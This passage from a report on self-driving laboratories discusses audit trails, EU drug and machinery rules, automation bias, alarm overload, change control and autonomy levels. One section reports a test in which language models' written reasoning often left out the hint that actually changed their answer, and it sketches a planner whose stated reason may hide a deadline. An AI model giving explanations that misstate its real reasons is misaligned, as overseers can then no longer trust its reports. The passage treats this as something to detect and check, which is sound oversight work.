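A longer version, ALCOA+, adds that data should be complete, consistent, enduring and available. Completeness matters especially in a self-driving laboratory, because a planner that learns only from successful runs may repeat failed ones.

Both sets of rules are written as if people make the decisions. Part 11 refers to operators' entries and actions, and the draft annex requires the audit trail to capture "all manual user interactions". If an AI planner shortens a dose without human input, a literal reading would not require the audit trail to include the planner's proposal or the alternatives it rejected, though other rules would probably still require a production record of the dose itself. A company that runs such a planner should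 log it as it would a human user.

The wording may still change. *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that the drafting group had about 2,900 comments to work through in April 2026. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for a final text. Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* still described the revision as a work in progress on 25 November.

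### Able Laboratories

The collapse of Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, shows the risk of not checking reports against the original electronic data. In 2005, inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration found that laboratory staff had altered test data so that failing batches appeared to pass. The computers attached to the test instruments still held results that contradicted the official reports, but the company's quality staff had not reviewed the electronic data or the audit trails before releasing batches.

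Able recalled its entire product line in May 2005 and filed for bankruptcy that summer. Four former employees pleaded guilty in 2007. The electronic records had survived and were good enough to expose the fraud, so better record-keeping technology would have made little difference. Able needed someone outside the laboratory to read the records. Under the draft annex, people not involved in the work should review the audit trail, normally before the company releases the batch.

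### Logging duties for machinery

Outside the drug industry, few rules have required factories to keep logs of automated decisions. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, introduces two such duties for manufacturers, with different retention periods.

A machine must be able to log interventions in its safety software and each new version uploaded after the sale, and the log must remain available for five years after the upload. If a machine's behaviour can evolve by itself and it works with some autonomy, its software-based safety systems must also record data about their safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for one year after it is collected.

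Suppose a manufacturer updates the camera model that stops the reactor cell's arm on 1 March 2027, and the model fails to stop the arm for a technician the same day. The decision data may disappear after 1 March 2028, while the log of the update lasts until 1 March 2032. If the technician makes a claim in 2029, an investigator could find out which version was running but perhaps not what it detected. The company should therefore copy the decision data as soon as anyone reports an injury.

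The second duty covers software that performs a safety function, so a planner that only chooses recipes would fall outside it. The regulation also exempts machinery built specially for temporary research use in laboratories. The logs exist only so that a manufacturer can show a national authority, on request, that the machine meets the rules, and the regulation gives an injured worker no right to see them.

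In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) make a related complaint on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine an AI-assisted forklift that fails to brake for a colleague and leaves no record to show the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. In May 2026, EU lawmakers took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which include automatic logging. The Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani fear that these will be weaker, but nobody can check until the Commission publishes them.

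### The A-Lab dispute

Records also let outsiders check scientific claims. In November 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software decided whether each product was the intended compound.

For that last step, the laboratory aimed X-rays at each powder. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks. The software then adjusted a model of the expected crystal until its calculated pattern matched the measured one as closely as possible. This method, called Rietveld refinement, takes judgment because a wrong model can often produce a passable match.

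Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, slightly more than the A-Lab paper's headline figure, and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated refinements unreliable and argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different metals share the same crystal positions at random. The A-Lab's targets had each metal in its own position. That ordering usually adds small extra peaks to the diffraction pattern, so if those peaks are missing, the simpler explanation is the known, disordered compound.

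Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, replied that the work was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a human expert could refine the patterns better than the software had. The paper's title originally included the phrase "novel materials", which has since been changed to "inorganic materials". Zhang, Wu and colleagues cite the paper under the newer title.

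The critics could make their case because the A-Lab team had published its X-ray patterns and the software's fits, so anyone with the right training could fit a different model to the same measurements. But outsiders did not have the powders, so they couldn't measure the composition of a doubtful product or look for faint peaks with a better instrument. Keeping a little of each product would help with such disputes. Drug manufacturers already do this, and Paris reports that regulators are updating the EU's separate annex on reference and retention samples.

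The argument was about what the measurements meant. It did not depend on whether the robots had followed their instructions, so even a flawless log of every furnace temperature would not have settled it.

### Too much to read

The log of AutoDNA's long run would have about 68,000 entries if each of its 11,382 operations had six, as in the table for the reactor cell. A person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 190 hours, almost as long as the run itself. Sensor readings and video would add far more to review.

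The draft annex states that reading every entry may not be effective and that reviews should concentrate on the greatest risks. In the reactor cell, software could pick out entries where the pump and balance readings differ by more than 2%, a command needed a second attempt, or somebody changed a limit. A chemist might then have ten entries to read in the morning instead of several hundred. The chemist should also read a few entries chosen at random, because the selection rules may miss some problems.

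Some errors become visible only when records are compared. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* describes a drug company that used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of production problems. Quality staff approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months of records showed that the tool had never graded a problem at one site as high risk, although some should have been. Its developers had trained it at a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and the tool gave low grades to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". The reviewers found the error only because the company had kept the grades in a form that allowed comparison between sites.

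### Secrets and surveillance

A rival could use a complete record of a process to copy it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish hashes or simplified substitutes in place of confidential details. A hash lets a company prove later that it has not changed a file, without revealing the file now. But a hash of a single setting offers little secrecy. If a rival knows the setting is a temperature between 0 and 200 °C, it can hash every whole number in that range and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the setting before hashing prevents this. Outsiders still can't check the science until the company shows them the file, so someone independent needs access to the originals, under a confidentiality agreement, when there is an accident investigation or a disputed result.

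Machine records often track people too. A log that shows who opened the cell door, when and for how long can help to explain an accident, but a manager could also use it to rank technicians by speed. Technicians who know this may hurry, avoid stopping the cell or ask a colleague to log in for them, all of which make the work less safe and the record less accurate. Regulators want each action to be attributable to one person, so a company can't solve this by removing names. It can point its cameras at the vessels instead of the room, keep names in a separate file that only investigators may open, and agree with staff in writing that it will not use the logs to judge performance.

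### An AI's stated reasons

A language model can write an explanation for each choice it makes, but that explanation may not be the real reason for the choice. In a 2025 test, researchers at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint to the answer and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These are old models and the questions had nothing to do with laboratories, but the result is a good reason to label explanations in the log as model output, not as the reasons for the choices.

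Suppose the planner shortens a dose from 40 minutes to 33 and writes that this should improve the yield. It may have been responding to a line in its instructions about finishing 12 vessels by morning. If the log contains the full instructions, the data the planner had, and the model's version and settings, the team can check by removing that line and running the planner again several times. If it now proposes 40 minutes in nearly every run, the deadline probably drove the choice. The team can run this test only while it has that version of the model, which an outside supplier may withdraw at any time.

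## Named human responsibility

A complete record can show that the planner shortened a dose and that a chemist approved it, but not whether the chemist had a real chance to object. To have that chance, the accountable person needs a defined decision to make, the competence and information to make it, time to act, and authority to stop the work even if that means losing a batch. Suppose a chemist gets an automated call at two in the morning about a deviation in vessel 7 of the reactor cell and must decide whether to continue. The chemist knows the reaction and has authority to stop the run, but the call doesn't give the temperature or dose, so the chemist can only guess.

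### Approval, supervision, release and liability

Approval is the decision, made before a run, that the recipes and limits are acceptable. Supervision means watching the run and stepping in. Release is the decision that a product may leave the site or that a result is fit to use. Liability determines who pays or faces punishment after harm. A company should divide these duties because they need different skills and create different temptations. For example, a chemist who has promised a customer a delivery date is the wrong person to decide whether a doubtful batch is good enough.

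Liability usually falls on the employer but can reach an individual, though only after the harm is done. In December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns when a chemical that ignites in air spilled from a syringe. Two months earlier, university inspectors had found people in the laboratory working without lab coats, but they did not stop the work, and nobody had corrected the problem by the time of the accident. Prosecutors charged both the university and Patrick Harran, the professor who ran the laboratory. The university settled by promising safety improvements, and Harran agreed to 800 hours of community service and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre.

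### Existing roles

In the European Union, a medicine can't go on sale until a Qualified Person has certified the batch. ECA's *Will the EU Concept of the QP spread the World?* explains that EU directives set the education and experience this person needs. In a draft of the detailed rules, known as Annex 16, the European Commission (2016) divides release into three steps. Someone checks how the company made and tested the batch, the Qualified Person certifies that it complies with the rules, and someone marks it as released. A colleague may take the last step if a written procedure allows it.

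One person can't watch every stage of production, so the Qualified Person may delegate much of the work. ECA's *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* counts 21 responsibilities that may be delegated, provided the Qualified Person has "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The role is a good model for releasing the reactor cell's product, because a finished batch can wait a day for a decision. It is a poor model for supervising the cell at night, when a hot vessel can't wait that long.

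US workplace rules require laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to appoint a chemical hygiene officer, an employee who gives technical guidance on the laboratory's safety plan. The officer must have suitable training or experience but doesn't need a particular degree. The rules don't give the officer the power to stop an experiment, so the employer has to grant it. The plan must state which operations need approval in advance, and a self-driving laboratory could include the use of new reagents proposed by its planner.

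US institutions that receive federal health research funding need approval from a biosafety committee for certain genetic experiments. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A committee has more expertise than one person, and outsiders may ask questions that colleagues avoid. But a committee can't respond overnight when an AI agent rewrites a procedure. It can approve the limits of the work, while the lead researcher is responsible for keeping the work within them.

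Responsibility for an industrial robot is usually split among three parties. The manufacturer designs the arm and states how quickly it stops. The integrator combines the arm with a gripper, a fence and other machines, and assesses the risks of the whole cell. The employer trains the staff, maintains the equipment and enforces lockout. None of these duties clearly covers a recipe that an AI planner writes two years after the cell enters service, so the company running the cell has to decide who is responsible for it.

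The Royal Navy faces a similar gap. *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, by Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, describes the Navy's system of duty holders, in which a person's seniority determines how much risk to life they may accept. A commanding officer manages minor risks, and major ones go to someone more senior. Separate organisations check that equipment is safe and that people can operate it safely. Spayne and colleagues argue that this division fails for autonomous systems, because an AI model makes judgements that once belonged to a trained person, and the organisations that train people cannot examine a model's training data. They propose adding a third kind of assurance, and were still testing the proposal in interviews.

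*Safe-SDL* proposes dividing responsibility in laboratories by layer. Scientists answer for the purpose of the research, safety engineers for the limits, and equipment suppliers for making sure the machines carry out the software's commands. This is a sensible start, but people need to be able to reach a specific person, so the reactor cell's list should have a name and a deputy beside every entry.

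| Decision | Accountable person | Remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the operating domain | Process safety engineer, with a second reviewer | Yes, in working hours |
| Put a new version of the planner into use | Automation engineer | Yes, in working hours |
| Approve the night's recipes | Duty chemist | No, the chemist inspects the cell first |
| Stop or hold a run at night | On-call chemist | Yes |
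| Restart after a safety stop | On-call chemist | No, someone must look inside the fence |
| Enter the cell for repairs | Technician who holds the lockout key | No |
| Release the product | Quality manager | Yes, from the records |
| Decide how many cells one person supervises | Site director | Yes |

The on-call chemist should accept the duty by name before 7 p.m. If nobody accepts it, the night run doesn't start. If the chemist doesn't answer a call within a few minutes, the cell should go to its safe state and phone the deputy.

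### How much can a remote supervisor do?

A person who responds to an alarm can be part of a safety function, together with the sensor, the alarm and the valve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* allows this, but a company that claims the function reduces a risk by a factor of more than ten has to treat the whole arrangement, including the person, as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511. A function that reduces a risk by a factor of ten fails one time in ten when it is needed. The cut-off on the production tank is allowed to fail only once in 200, so a phone call to a chemist can't replace it.

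Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, goes further, saying protection against major hazards must not depend on a person's response to an alarm. The person has to detect the alarm, diagnose the cause, work out a response and carry it out in time. Suppose a sleeping chemist needs three minutes to wake and find the phone, two to log in, five to understand the readings and one to act. The response would take 11 minutes, but after a 16-minute dose the liquid would boil about seven minutes after the cooling failed.

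The supervisor may also have too much to do. Suppose one person supervises 12 cells, each cell raises two alerts an hour, and each alert takes five minutes to handle. The 24 alerts that arrive every hour then take two hours to handle. If the supervisor starts at seven in the evening and handles the alerts in order, one that arrives at midnight will wait until five in the morning.

Cutting the work to just under an hour per hour isn't enough, because alerts sometimes arrive in clusters. If they arrive at random, each takes s minutes, and the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, then

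average wait = ρs ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Cells per supervisor | Alerts an hour | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 50% | 2.5 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 67% | 5 minutes |
| 5 | 10 | 83% | 12.5 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 12 | 24 | 200% | Keeps growing |

EEMUA 191, a widely used alarm-system guide from an association of industrial equipment users, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. That is six an hour, the rate for three cells in the table. Emerson, which makes industrial control systems, gives an example target of fewer than 12 alarms an hour and a limit of 18, above which a company should act. The rate for 12 cells exceeds both of Emerson's figures. If each alarm takes five minutes, even 12 an hour would leave the supervisor no spare time, so the team should measure how long its own alerts take before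 adopting another organization's limit.

The formula assumes that alerts are independent. If all 12 cells share one chiller and it fails, they raise 12 alarms at once, and the last one waits 55 minutes. EEMUA 191 recommends fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, and IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, gives more than ten in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood. The software should report the chiller failure as one alarm and list the affected cells under it. By the principles in HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. Routine messages, such as a notice that a vessel has finished normally, need no response, so they shouldn't wake anybody and can be left until morning.

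### Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning strike disrupted the oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. For several hours, operators received an alarm every two or three seconds. In the 11 minutes before an explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. According to Human Factors 101, the system displayed most of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, although many were only for information. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in a vessel, which overfilled. The explosion caused about £48 million of damage.

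HSE's investigation also found that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and that staff had tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Fewer alarms would have helped the operators, but they also needed a correct valve reading and a clear rule for when to stop. For the reactor cell, such a rule might be that the on-call chemist stops every affected run if two alarms remain unexplained after five minutes, and that no manager may criticise the chemist for the lost batches.

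### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify. The operator keeps the rest, including taking over when something happens that the designers didn't foresee.

The operator also gets less practice. People keep a skill by using it and seeing the results, so someone who only watches an automatic process gradually loses the ability to run it. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they used to run the process by hand, which their successors never did. Watching is also difficult, because people can't pay attention for much more than half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions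 than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this loss of skill at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. A chemist who has approved hundreds of the planner's dosing schedules but has not worked one out by hand for a year could lose skill in the same way.

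### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems the system doesn't report and to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted them.

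Experience reduces the tendency to follow wrong automated suggestions but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

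In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested how well 44 doctors in Pakistan reviewed language-model output. The doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost about 28 points on each.

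None of these experiments involved a chemical plant, and their error rates were far higher than a good planner's would be. But rare errors may be even harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

These results bear on draft Annex 22, a rule on AI in drug manufacturing that European regulators are now writing. If a company has tested a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, then under the draft the company must describe that person's responsibility and monitor their performance "like any other manual process" (PIC/S). ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* adds that the company may have to review every output of the model. Monitoring the reviewer is a good idea, but the experiments give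 little reason to test a model less because a person will check it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft and expected a final text by the end of the year.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Making someone accountable can reduce automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some participants that they would have to justify their performance. Those held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than participants who were not held accountable. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have this effect. A company that names a night supervisor but judges that person by the number of finished vessels may therefore see little benefit.

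Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested methods such as asking for a decision first or making people wait for the suggestion, with 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than AI explanations did, but participants liked them less. The duty chemist could write down the shortest and longest acceptable dosing times before seeing the planner's figure. That is practical for a few unfamiliar recipes a night, but probably not for every routine one.

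A good display helps the chemist see what needs a decision. *Safe-SDL* describes Osprey, a system that requires a person to approve each plan before the hardware moves. Osprey shows the order of the steps, the resources they need, and a safety assessment with its level of confidence. *Safe-SDL* warns that human oversight could otherwise become a "rubber-stamp function", but reports no test of whether Osprey's reviewers catch more of the dangerous plans.

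Rejecting a plan should also be easy. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. In the reactor cell, the chemist should be able to reject a recipe with one click and a short reason, and leave the planner to write a new one.

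Practice with failures also helps. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The company could insert a few unsafe recipes into the approval queue, after making sure the software can't send them to the pump. The chemist would get practice, and the company would learn how many unsafe recipes the chemist approves. Monthly exercises with water in the vessels would do the same for manual control.

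Adding a second person does not reliably reduce errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews in flight simulations made about as many automation-related errors as individuals did. This is another reason for the reactor cell's two reviewers to decide separately.

### The dispute over AutoDNA

Julius Lucks worried that AutoDNA's users lose track of an operation once they have set it up. "It's really important to have the human in the loop," he said, as Turner reports. Haibo Chen, one of the developers, replied that the laboratory would need authorisation steps and a pause control.

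Their disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Chen accepts that people need more control than a button at the start. Where to put that control remains open. 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, explains that in earlier AI-run laboratories, experts usually configured the instruments, fixed the procedure and set the rules for improving it. They had to understand the experiment before it began. AutoDNA's agents now do much of that work, so a person may approve a run without thinking through its steps.

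Approving every operation would be impractical and would not restore that understanding. The five stages 江 lists in AutoDNA's longest run are encoding the data, making the DNA, storing it, sequencing it and decoding the result. Requiring approval before each stage would involve only five decisions, and each could cover something a biologist can judge, such as which strands to make.

Others want people to do less. A scientist quoted in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, compares laboratories with driverless cars and wants people to choose the destinations, but says "We do not need humans to always execute the driving." The comparison depends on statistics that compare driverless cars with human drivers in the same environment. Self-driving laboratories have no such record, and each one may be built differently. The scientist's view is already reasonable for moving microlitres of harmless DNA.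 But when a reaction can boil within minutes, people should keep control of the limits, and automatic safeguards should stop the reaction in an emergency.

Chen's pause control would also need testing. Pausing AutoDNA while it is working might spoil a sample, so someone on site has to know which operations can wait and for how long. Otherwise a supervisor may hesitate to press the button.

### Who takes the blame?

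The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that a named person may take the blame for a system they barely controlled. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares such a person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In the same way, blaming the human operator protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light led operators to believe a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame still fell on the operators.

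The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a harder case. Uber's automated test car hit Elaine Herzberg while the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but they also found that Uber had done too little to assess the risks, supervise its drivers or counter the complacency that automation produces. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving.

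The driver could have looked up, so the driver bore some responsibility. But Uber had chosen a design that depended on one person staying alert through hours of uneventful driving, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people are bad at that.

Elish's objection is strong where a company names someone as responsible without giving them the means to do the job. It doesn't justify leaving the role empty, because then a warning may reach six people and nobody acts. A company can reduce the danger Elish describes by making each person answer only for what they could control, and by recording who made the decisions that shaped the job. If the on-call chemist misses an alarm at midnight because 12 cells have produced five hours of unfinished work, the chemist's log shows a missed alarm, but the site director who assigned 12 cells to one chemist should answer for it.

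## Review after start-up

Every approval of the reactor cell depends on facts that can change. For example, the site director assigns three cells to one chemist because each cell raises two alerts an hour, but a worn pump might double that rate. Sensors drift, suppliers change their materials, engineers update software, and people find quicker ways to work. A technician who is tired of an interlock stopping the arm during cleaning may tape a magnet over the door switch and forget to remove it.

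Even a small drift in a temperature probe can push a process past its safety cap. Suppose the probe reads too high, by an extra 0.25 °C each month. The controller keeps the reading at 60 °C, so the vessel gradually gets colder. If the reaction slows threefold for every 10 °C drop, more unreacted reagent builds up in the colder vessel, and the peak temperature after a cooling failure rises. With a 33-minute dose, that peak is just under the team's 77 °C cap after four months and about 78 °C after a year, while the log still shows 60 °C for every run.

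In a 1995 analysis, HSE traced 34 control-system incidents to their main causes. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that changes after commissioning accounted for 20% and operation and maintenance for 15%, so about a third of the incidents originated after start-up. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) maintains that the analysis's lessons still apply, but the sample is small and predates the AI models that now plan experiments.

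### Changing the planning model

Change control requires people to assess, test and approve a change before it takes effect. Suppose a chemist asks to replace version 3.1 of the reactor cell's planner with version 4, which should find good recipes in half as many runs. The request states the exact version, the reason for the change, every system the planner connects to, and how to restore version 3.1.

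A process safety engineer and a second chemist then carry out a hazard review, asking what version 4 might do that version 3.1 did not. The operating domain stays the same, but the new planner may work closer to the domain's limits. If version 3.1 used nearly the shortest permitted dose in one run out of 50, and version 4 does so in half its runs, the cell will run about 42 such doses a week instead of one or two. Any error in that limit would then affect 25 times as many runs.

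People sometimes skip this review because a change looks too small to need one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Synthron Case Study* (2007) describes a paint-additive maker in North Carolina that received an order slightly larger than its usual batch. Managers scaled up the recipe and put all the extra monomer, the ingredient that reacts, into the reactor at the start. This more than doubled the rate of heat release, the cooling system could not keep up, and the reaction ran away. In the reactor cell, a technician may replace tubing with the same part without a review, but installing any other tubing requires one.

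The team then tests version 4 in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Version 4 receives the data behind 500 past decisions, plus 20 planted problems such as a stopped stirrer | Riskier choices and missed hazards |
| Shadow running | Version 3.1 runs the cell for two weeks while version 4's proposals go only to a log | Poor choices on current data |
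| Water runs | Version 4 runs the cell with water in the vessels | Wrong units and lost messages |
| Attended runs | Version 4 runs real recipes by day with a chemist present | Chemistry that the earlier tests lacked |

The team sets the pass marks before it sees any results. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the draft European rule on AI in drug manufacturing, would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The team therefore has to measure version 3.1 on the same tests. The draft would also keep the people who train a model away from the test data, so nobody can tune the model to pass.

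If version 4 passes, the automation engineer approves that exact version for one cell. Version 4 runs there by day for a week, then at night, before it moves to other cells.

The team also prepares a rollback to version 3.1 and agrees in advance when to use it, such as after two refused doses in one night. The on-call chemist can order it alone, because it restores a planner the company has already approved. The switch should happen between vessels, not in the middle of a dose, and the software should hold any recipes version 4 left in the queue. If an outside company hosts the model, the contract should require it to keep the old version available. The team should practise the rollback with water, because version 3.1 may not be able to read data version 4 saved.

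Using a model at a new site can matter as much as changing the model. The drug company described in Pharmaceutical Online found that its tool had underrated problems at a packaging site. The company then began to require a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on.

### Checks while the cell is in service

Change control covers only the changes that somebody requests. The company needs other routines to find the rest.

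| Routine | Trigger | Who acts | What stops the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof test | A fixed date, or a repair | Technician | A failed or overdue test |
| Drift monitoring | Every run | Software, then the automation engineer | Drift beyond a set limit, or missing data |
| Near-miss report | A safeguard acts, or a person notices a problem | Duty chemist | Only one safeguard was left |
| Incident investigation | An injury, fire, leak or overheated vessel | Investigator from another team | The incident itself, until someone has fixed and tested the cause |
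| Periodic review | Every six months, or after ten changes | Process safety engineer and an outsider | A limit that no longer has enough margin |

**Proof tests** check that a safety function still does its whole job. To test the coolant cut-off, a technician puts water in the vessel, shuts off the coolant and checks that the feed valve closes in time. The technician should do this before cleaning or adjusting anything, because cleaning a sticky valve would hide the fault.

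Some faults escape a test. A valve might seal at normal pressure but leak at the higher pressure of a reaction. Suppose the yearly test of the production tank's cut-off finds 80% of dangerous failures, and the other 20% stay hidden until the company replaces the equipment after ten years. A yearly interval gives an average failure probability of 0.0044, and a ten-year interval gives 0.044, so

average probability of failure = 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044 ≈ 0.012

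The cut-off may pass every yearly test and still be more than twice as likely to fail as the company's target of 0.005 allows.

**Drift monitoring** looks for slow changes between tests. In the production tank, cooling limits the dosing rate, so mineral scale on the cooled wall is a hazard. Suppose scale reduces heat transfer by 0.25 percentage points a day. An alarm set at a 10-point loss would go off on day 40. Software can detect the trend sooner by adding up the daily shortfalls:

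Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + dₙ − 1.25)

Here dₙ is the shortfall on day n, and subtracting 1.25 points keeps ordinary measurement noise from building up. With an alarm at S = 20, the software detects the scale on about day 18, when the loss is only 4.5 points.

AI models need similar monitoring. The draft annex calls for companies to track a model's performance and to check whether its inputs still resemble the data it was meant for. A model that analyzes camera images may get worse because a lamp has dimmed, even if the software hasn't changed.

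**Near-miss reporting** needs some automation at night, when nobody is in the cell. The software can file a report whenever a safeguard acts, and the duty chemist then considers what would have happened if that safeguard had failed. For example, a blocked four-minute dose is a minor event if the pump was too slow to deliver it anyway. It is serious if a technician had just fitted wider tubing, because the pump could then have delivered the dose fast enough for a cooling failure to boil the mixture.

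*Safe-SDL* recommends treating near misses as chances to improve rather than occasions for blame, and sharing anonymous reports between laboratories. Managers should interpret the number of reports carefully, since a drop may only mean that people have stopped reporting. Bonuses for months without incidents encourage people not to report.

**Incident investigation** starts with preserving the evidence, including the vessel's contents and the settings. The investigator should not report to the person who approved the run. Each remedy needs a named owner, a deadline and a test that reproduces the original fault.

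**Periodic review** considers small changes together. If a new supplier's reagent is 3% stronger, the peak after a cooling failure is about 76.8 °C, below the 77 °C cap. A probe that reads 0.8 °C high has the same effect. Together, the two changes give a peak of about 77.3 °C, above the cap, although each passed its own review.

### Six levels of autonomy

Review can also expand what a system may do. *Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy for laboratories.

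| Level | Name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual | People control everything, and the AI advises |
| 1 | Assisted | A person approves each step |
| 2 | Human-on-the-loop | The AI runs the work while a person watches continuously |
| 3 | Bounded autonomy | The AI works alone inside a strict operating domain, with a person on standby |
| 4 | Supervised autonomy | The AI works alone for long periods, and people check periodically |
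| 5 | Full autonomy | The AI works independently, which *Safe-SDL* considers unachievable at present |

The reactor cell's night runs are at level 3. *Safe-SDL* proposes that a system move from level 2 to level 3 only after enough incident-free operations to validate its safety statistically, "typically hundreds". An incident or a broken limit would automatically send it back down, and it could advance again only after people had found and corrected the cause. Basing promotion on evidence instead of a timetable is sensible, as is automatic demotion. Whether hundreds of operations are enough depends on how bad an incident could be.

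If each run has a probability p of an incident, and the runs are independent and similar, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996.)

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the incident rate | Time needed at 12 runs a night |
|---|---|---|
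| 30 | About 10% | 3 nights |
| 300 | 1% | 25 nights |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 680 years |

Even after 300 clean runs, the incident rate could still be 1%, which would mean an incident in the cell roughly every eight nights. That might be acceptable for spilled water but not for a fire.

The calculation also depends on how the laboratory counts runs. If it restarts the count after every incident and waits for 300 clean runs in a row, a system with a true incident rate of 1% will eventually qualify, after about 1,900 runs on average. At 12 runs a night, that takes just over five months. The laboratory should therefore keep earlier incidents in the count unless it can show it has removed their cause. One incident in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the incident rate to about 1.6%.

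Runs also have to be similar to count as evidence about each other. If the 300 runs consist of ten recipes repeated 30 times each, they provide a lot of evidence about those recipes but little about an eleventh. For a hazard that depends on the recipe, the laboratory has only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26%.

A person was watching during every run that counts towards a promotion from level 2 to level 3. The record may show 300 successes even if the chemist stepped in during six of those runs to stop a vessel from overheating. Those six should count as failures, because at level 3 nobody would have been there to step in.

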